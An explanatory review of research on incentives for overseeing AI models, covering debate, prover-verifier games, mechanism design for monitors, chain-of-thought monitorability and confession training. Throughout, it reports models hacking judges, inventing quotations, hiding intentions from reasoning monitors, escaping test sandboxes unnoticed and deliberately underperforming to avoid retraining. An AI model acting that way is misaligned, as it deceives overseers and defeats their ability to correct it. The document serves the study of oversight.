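Rhetoric can outweigh the small advantage that honest agents had in the study by Carro and colleagues, which was only 7.6 percentage points over a coin toss. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early anchoring claim. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them,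 whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effects might cancel out if both debaters used the same tactics, but Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising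 them. A designer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

#### Training with a critic

All of these studies used existing models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver earned r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r.

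| Source of the solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is modest, but the difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as accurate as before and the solver kept most of its gains. Keeping those gains is valuable on tasks with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

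The critic itself did not become honest. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and instead objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Its payoffs explain this behaviour, because a critic that faces a correct solution and earns 1 − r can win only by misleading the judge, whereas an agent in the original form of debate can choose to defend the truth.

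The designers also had to limit how much the critic could write, because the judge favoured long criticisms and the critic otherwise won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues that raised accuracy, but in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

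In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test because a goal a model has learned may be harder to remove than one in its prompt.

### Prover-verifier games

Payoffs that partly overlap can give an agent a reason to help the overseer understand. In Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a small model called the verifier learns to tell whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. These payoffs meet the paper's conditions:

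| Solution and verdict | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, rejected | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The helpful prover and the verifier both earn more in the first row than in the second, so the prover benefits from writing solutions that the verifier can follow. The helpful prover gains nothing when the verifier accepts a mistake. The sneaky prover's rewards conflict with the verifier's, and the verifier learns from its misleading solutions. The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, never changed.

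As training progressed, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the training also produces a skilled deceiver. In theory, if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover can produce any solution, an equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier accepts every helpful solution and no prover can get it to accept a wrong one.

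The drawback of this overlap is that the designer must know which solutions are correct to reward the two roles, whereas debate needs only a judge. The helpful prover, trained to write clear solutions, also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removes this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check.

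### Agents whose goals the designer does not know

In debates and prover-verifier games, the designer sets the agents' rewards and assumes that they want nothing else. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead considers agents that already have goals and abilities unknown to the designer. The designer can only add rewards to those goals or restrict what the agents may do.

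In most of their examples, the right action is a number θ, such as the correct dose of a drug. The agent knows θ and chooses an action a. The human's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the agent's is

−(a − θ − b)²

so the agent would like to overshoot by b, its bias. A designer who knew b could add a reward of −2ba. The agent's total payoff would then equal −(a − θ)² plus terms that it cannot affect, and its best action would be θ. The examples below are ways to achieve this without knowing b.

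#### Coupling two agents' rewards

Suppose two agents have opposite biases of equal size. The designer knows this but not how large the biases are. For this case, the reward that Bergemann and colleagues derive is simply a penalty for disagreement:

−½(1/η − 1)(a₂ − a₁)²

where η is a small number that the designer chooses. At η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference between the actions. Let θ be 50, with biases of −10 and +10. Left alone, the agents would choose 40 and 60. With the penalty, the first agent's best action is

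a₁ = (40 + 4.5a₂)/5.5

which is about 56.4 if the second agent chooses 60, and 49 if it chooses 51. The second agent's best action depends on the first's in the same way, and the only equilibrium is 49 and 51. Reducing η brings both as close to 50 as the designer likes.

The compromise is accurate because the agents' biases are in opposite directions. If both had a bias of +10, they would agree on 60 and incur no penalty, just as annotators who share a mistake are rewarded when their pay depends on agreement. If the biases were −10 and +20, this penalty would produce 53.5 and 56.5. A designer who knew that the second bias was always opposite and twice as large could correct this by penalising the second agent a little over twice as heavily for disagreement, which would give 48.5 and 51.5.

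In general, the designer must know what one agent's bias would be for every possible bias of the other, and one bias must fall as the other rises. The gap between the agents' actions then determines both biases, and the rewards cancel them. Each agent must also know θ and be able to work out the other's bias from its own. If the biases can vary independently, the gap no longer identifies them, and how best to couple the rewards is an open problem.

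#### Scoring agents on what they expect of each other

Bergemann and colleagues apply peer prediction to agents' goals and abilities as well as to what they know. In their example, there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and two agents each see a private signal, H or L. Both see H in state 1, while in state 0 one sees H and the other sees L. An agent that sees H therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the other having seen H, and an agent that sees L is certain that the other saw H. The human wants both agents to act only in state 1, but each agent gains 1 by acting in either state.

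The designer asks for the signals and scores each report by how well the belief that goes with it predicts the other agent's report.

| True signal | Average score for the truth | Average score for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 1 | 7/9 |

Telling the truth scores 2/9 more in both cases. The designer multiplies the score by a large number, subtracts whatever the agent would gain from the action itself, and sets an infinite penalty for any action other than the one the reports call for. If a lie could still bring an agent up to 10, multiplying the score by 45 would make honesty at least as good. The designer can use this method to get agents to follow any plan they can carry out.

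This result requires that any two kinds of agent hold different beliefs about the others, and that the designer know which beliefs go with which kind. If the beliefs are similar, the rewards must be enormous. For example, if two kinds of agent put the chance that the other saw H at 2/3 and 0.65, the multiplier would have to be 18,000 instead of 45. No employer could pay that, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that an AI's reward need not cost money and has no upper limit. Training algorithms weaken this argument. GRPO, for example, rescales each group's rewards, so a designer cannot override a model's existing goals just by using larger numbers. Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium, and the agents may be able to coordinate on another.

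#### A biased monitor with a restricted menu

A designer may want a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. In the next example, the weaker model, called the monitor, does not observe θ and cannot do the task, but it can detect how biased the stronger model is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w, so its payoff is highest when the action is θ + w.

Let θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let w be 0.1. The table gives the human's average loss, calculated from the paper's formulas, for a strong model with no bias and for one with a bias of 0.3.

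| What the monitor can do | Strong model's bias is 0 | Strong model's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model or impose a fixed action | 0 | 0.09 |
| Limit which actions the model may take | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set any reward | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Choose from the restricted menu | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that can set any reward makes the strong model share the monitor's bias. This helps if the strong model was more biased than the monitor, and hurts if it was unbiased.

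The restricted menu contains one reward schedule for each bias that the monitor might report. If it reports a bias of r, the schedule treats actions as follows:

- Actions between 0 and 1 earn −2ra, which exactly cancels a bias of r.
- Two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, earn just enough to tempt a model that is still biased after this correction.
- All other actions are forbidden.

Suppose the strong model's bias is 0.3. If the monitor reports 0.3, the model chooses θ, and the monitor's loss is 0.01. The monitor could get its preferred action by reporting 0.2, which would make the model overshoot θ by 0.1. But the model would then jump to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9, raising the monitor's average loss to about 0.056, so the monitor reports the truth. The designer needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If that limit is 0.1, any upper extreme action above about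 1.56 is enough, provided the lower one is the same distance from the middle of the range.

This threat is dangerous if the monitor makes an honest mistake. If it underestimates the bias by 0.1, the strong model takes the extreme action a tenth of the time, and the human's average loss is about 0.08. The same mistake would lead to a loss of 0.04 if the monitor could set any reward. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the monitor sees the bias exactly.

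#### Agents that hide their ability

The monitor's report is useful only if the strong model behaves naturally while it is being observed. The model may instead hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass one that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues ask when a designer can still learn from test scores.

In the example, a model of capability c can take any action up to c, and the designer sets a cap on its actions based on its score. The cap could represent a spending limit or access to tools. If the designer knew the model's bias b, the best cap would be 1 − b, or c if c is lower.

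| Capability | Bias and best cap, if bias falls with capability | Bias and best cap, if bias rises with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3, cap 0.5 | 0.1, cap 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.2, cap 0.75 | 0.2, cap 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1, cap 0.9 | 0.3, cap 0.7 |

If more capable models are less biased, a higher score brings a looser cap. No model gains by hiding its ability, and the designer does as well as if it knew everything. If more capable models are more biased, the strongest model can pass itself off as one of capability 0.75 and get a cap of 0.75 instead of 0.7. The designer's best option is then to set the same cap for every model, so testing adds nothing. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75.

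Leading AI companies tie the conditions for releasing a model to its measured capabilities. If a high score brings tighter restrictions, a capable model has a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to having the ability removed.

### From theorems to trained models

Bergemann and colleagues ran no experiments and call their examples deliberately stylised. The quadratic payoffs require the designer to measure how far apart two actions are. This is easy for doses or budgets, but the distance between two repairs to a program has no obvious numerical measure. Under their classification, rewards achieve nothing if the designer can measure neither the action nor the state.

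The outcome also depends on whether the reward is promised to the agents or used to train them. The penalty for disagreement led to 49 and 51 because the agents still wanted 40 and 60. If the penalty were the only training reward, the agents would do equally well with any number they both chose, and nothing would keep that number near 50. The theorem therefore fits agents that weigh a promised reward against goals they already have, which current models do not reliably do. In training, the reward may also change the bias it is meant to cancel.

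Debate is closer to practice, but its best-known theorem concerns what a judge can certify, whereas a designer needs to know what a model will learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should therefore make learning central. Debaters might cycle endlessly, as a solver and an auditor with opposed rewards can. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from different stages of training to check for this, and saw no clear cycles. Progress had largely stopped about 40% of the way through training, with accuracy still below what training with an answer key achieved, and they do not know why. They tested only mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to show that an argument is wrong.

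*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that agents can follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to disclose information they should not. Even if the honest side always won, the judge's verdict would not penalise this, because it depends only on who was right about the question.

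## Rewards for admitting misconduct, and penalties that teach concealment

An agent can lower the detection rate by hiding what it did. Heavier penalties for visible misconduct give it more reason to hide, so they may reduce what the overseer sees without reducing the misconduct.

### When hiding pays

Suppose the agent can spend k on concealment, which cuts the detection rate from q to q′. Hidden cheating then beats open cheating when

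**(q − q′)(B + P) > k**

Raising the bonus or the penalty therefore makes hiding more attractive too. For honesty to be the best choice, the basic condition has to hold against the hidden version as well:

(q′ − a)(B + P) ≥ g − k

In the coding example, the detection rate was 0.3, the false alarm rate was 0.05 and the gain from cheating was 10, so a bonus and penalty that summed to 40 were just enough. If the model can halve the detection rate to 0.15 by giving up 2 of that gain, hiding reduces its expected loss from detection by 6, and the sum has to rise to 8/0.1 = 80.

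This can all happen in training without the model planning it. Penalties reduce the kinds of cheating that checks catch, but cheating that checks miss still scores well, so training makes it more common if the model ever tries it.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a model is about to cheat, its reasoning often mentions the plan, so developers use other models to read the reasoning and flag cheating. Developers might also want to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

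In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to leave those intentions out and went on cheating. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite the work as evidence that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do. A designer who uses these penalties is then worse off than one who leaves the reasoning alone, because the cheating continues and is harder to find.

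Penalties can also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may make the reasoning look good too. Developers who read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over many training runs, select for models whose reasoning reveals less. However, supervising the reasoning might teach a model to reason more safely, and it is unclear how the benefits compare with the harm.

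It is also unclear how much of this pressure a model can take before it becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning. At Anthropic, this affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI checked its own models and found no measurable loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing.

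Redwood Research mostly agreed but noted that these tests could miss rare concealment. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

#### The evidence of 2026

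Written reasoning has become less informative in newer models, for reasons that may have little to do with penalties. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. One likely reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down.

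The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its own testing. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

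*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

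In another test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

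These tests measure ability under instruction, not how often models conceal things in normal use. A version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64% of episodes. But the ability matters for payoff design because a more capable model has a lower k or q′ in the formula above, so a penalty that worked on last year's model may teach a more capable one to conceal its misconduct.

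### Paying for a confession

Models often have the information that the overseer lacks. In Ozer and Nti's experiment with contradictory tests, the three models that cheated recognised the contradiction while reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in their final reports in only 27%.

In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to pay for this information. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

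1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A new instruction asks for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have complied with, including unstated requirements, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies this score to the confession alone. Nothing the model admits can raise or lower the reward for its answer.

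The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. They used confession training 25% of the time, on different examples from those used to train the answers, according to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The judge did not need to know in advance whether an answer had broken a rule, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

#### What the model admitted

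The researchers then ran 12 sets of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one test, they asked the model for code that would solve a mathematics problem in nanoseconds, which no code could do. The model set the timer to zero, then admitted this in its confession. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, describes another test in which the model was given ten easy sums and warned that it would be retrained if it scored above half. It deliberately got five wrong, and admitted this too.

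In 11 of the 12 sets, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, which OpenAI calls the "false negative" rate. That rate is low partly because the model often behaved well. When it did misbehave, it confessed 74.3% of the time on average, according to Particle News' *openai tests confession channel to get ai models to admit misbehavior*.

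*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, breaks down the results of the five tests for hallucination, in which models state invented facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated. Both rates are approximate because the four shares add up to only 95.3%. An overseer who punished every confession would therefore often punish the model when it had done nothing wrong.

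Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with improved training, in which the model more often called its misbehaviour a failure instead of saying it was unsure. But results got worse on the test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases the model admitted to wrong answers but did not say that it had given them to stay below the threshold. An overseer reading such a confession might conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic.

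### What an admission should cost

An agent that has misbehaved compares the payoff from admitting it with the payoff from hiding it. Let R be the task reward for misbehaving and R₀ the smaller reward for behaving. The agent earns a bonus c if the judge considers its report honest. If the agent admits misconduct, the designer takes back a share x of its task reward. If it hides misconduct, the judge finds out with probability q, and the agent then loses the bonus and incurs a penalty P. For now, we assume that the judge believes every true report.

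| | Admits misconduct | Reports no misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves | at most (1 − x)R₀ + c | R₀ + c |
| Agent misbehaves | (1 − x)R + c | R + (1 − q)c − qP |

An agent that behaves never gains from a false admission. For one that misbehaves, admitting is at least as good as hiding when

**q(P + c) ≥ xR**

If it would admit, misbehaving is no better than behaving when

**xR ≥ R − R₀**

The amount taken back therefore has to be large enough to remove the gain from misconduct but small enough that the agent still admits it. Both are possible only if

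**q(P + c) ≥ R − R₀**

This is the basic condition for honesty when there are no false alarms, with R − R₀ as the gain from cheating. Asking for a confession does not remove this requirement.

In the coding example, an honest repair was worth 20 to the model and an undetected fake 30. If the bonus for an honest report is 20 and the penalty is 15, making an honest repair and reporting it truthfully is worth 40. Hiding a fake is worth 39.5 if the detection rate is 0.3, and 43 if it is 0.2.

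| Share taken back, x | Misbehave and admit | Best choice at q = 0.3 | Best choice at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Misbehave, admit | Misbehave, admit |
| 0.2 | 44 | Misbehave, admit | Misbehave, admit |
| 0.34 | 39.8 | Behave | Misbehave, hide |
| 0.5 | 35 | Behave | Misbehave, hide |

At the higher detection rate, taking back 34% stops the misconduct, and a model that had misbehaved anyway would still do better by admitting it. At the lower rate, q(P + c) is 7, less than the gain of 10, so the designer cannot stop the misconduct. The designer can still learn about it by taking back little or nothing, but taking back more would end the confessions.

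OpenAI's method sets x to zero. A model that has misbehaved then expects more reward from admitting it than from denying it, as long as the judge catches some false denials, but misbehaving still earns R − R₀ more than behaving. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to a tip line where offenders can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

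Keeping the two rewards apart also prevents the confession bonus from encouraging misconduct. It may be easier to prove a flagrant violation than to prove that an answer has no faults. If the judge accepted 95% of true admissions but only 80% of true reports of good conduct, a model that had misbehaved would earn 3 more on average from a bonus of 20. Training on the combined reward would then encourage misconduct. OpenAI applies the bonus only to the confession, so misconduct in the answer isn't rewarded for making the confession easier to verify.

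#### Using what the model admits

A developer will still want to act on the confessions. Using them to train away bad behaviour amounts to raising x indirectly, and the ML Safety Newsletter warns that this training would favour both models that behave well and models that misbehave and lie about it.

Repairing the task is probably safer. If a confession reveals that a coding test accepts a fake solution, engineers can fix the test without penalizing the model for the admission, which brings R closer to R₀ for every later attempt. This still selects for flaws that models never confess to exploiting, because those flaws stay in place.

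### Leniency for cartels

Competition authorities face the same conflict between getting admissions and deterring misconduct. Firms in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high, and outsiders can rarely prove it. Leniency programmes in the United States and the European Union spare the first member to report the cartel, while the others still face punishment.

Suppose two firms each face a fine of 100. The authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel by itself, and keeping the cartel going is worth 20 to each firm. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. One firm's payoffs are then:

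| | Other firm stays silent | Other firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 10 | −100 |
| Firm reports | 0 | −50 |

Without leniency, reporting would cost a firm 100 whatever its partner did, so the firm could never gain by reporting. With leniency, reporting is better if the firm thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its partner will report. Both firms staying silent is still an equilibrium, but leniency makes it fragile without the authority having to detect any more cartels.

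A single model has no partner who could report it, so only the first column of the table applies. Silence yields 10 there and reporting yields 0, so the incentive to confess has to come from the chance that the judge detects the misconduct itself. Leniency towards a single model also leaves no other offender to punish. When a cartel breaks up, the firm that reported second is still fined, so a firm considering joining has to expect a fine with some probability. With a lone model, any concession that encourages confession weakens the deterrent against misconduct.

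A designer with several agents could set up a similar race by waiving the penalty for the first agent to report a joint violation. But copies of one model are likely to reason alike, and if each expects the others to stay silent, none may report it.

### Whether the confessions are honest

The bonus cannot make a model report mistakes it has not noticed, though scoring confessions for completeness gives it a reason to look harder. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question honestly and never mention a problem nobody asked about, while its free-form reasoning might reveal the problem. In their early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias, which confessions are not designed to report.

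Confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, an advantage that matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative.

#### When the judge is wrong

A judge that a model can fool with a bad answer might also accept a false confession. Barak and colleagues reply that the judge need not be reliable, as long as it accepts the truth more often than a lie. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how, and if that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward than denying it.

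They tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. They did not run a comparison without confession training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the bonus caused.

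The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct that is hard to explain. Suppose the judge would notice it only once in a thousand cases, but would misunderstand a truthful explanation 5% of the time and mark it as inaccurate. The model would then earn the bonus 95% of the time by admitting the misconduct and 99.9% of the time by staying silent. A penalty of at least 49 times the bonus would restore the incentive in theory, but the model would hardly ever incur it during training.

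The designer could give the judge more computing time than the model had, or give a larger reward for the most serious true admission in a report. The designer could also include known opportunities to cheat in the training tasks and tell the judge what to look for. But, as with errors planted for a human reviewer, a capable model may learn to recognise these opportunities and confess only to taking them.

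#### Honesty or a better report

Training might teach a model to fill in the form well without making it more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly often before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in those confessions. There may have been little dishonesty to remove, in which case the improvement could have come from longer and more thorough reports.

The final tests used unfamiliar tasks and a different judge that looked for one specific misbehaviour, so the model had not just learned what the training judge scored highly. The improvement makes the reports more useful to an overseer, whatever caused it. The tests don't show what the model would do if it had something to gain by lying.

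*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter then cannot change the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training alters the weights that also produce the answers.

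Wang and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to testing models with a reason to lie. Some of their models had been trained to lie about particular facts. Further training on unrelated honest self-reports raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five tests. They also tried reserving a section of the output for honesty, much like a confession, but this worked no better than making the model more honest in ordinary conversation.
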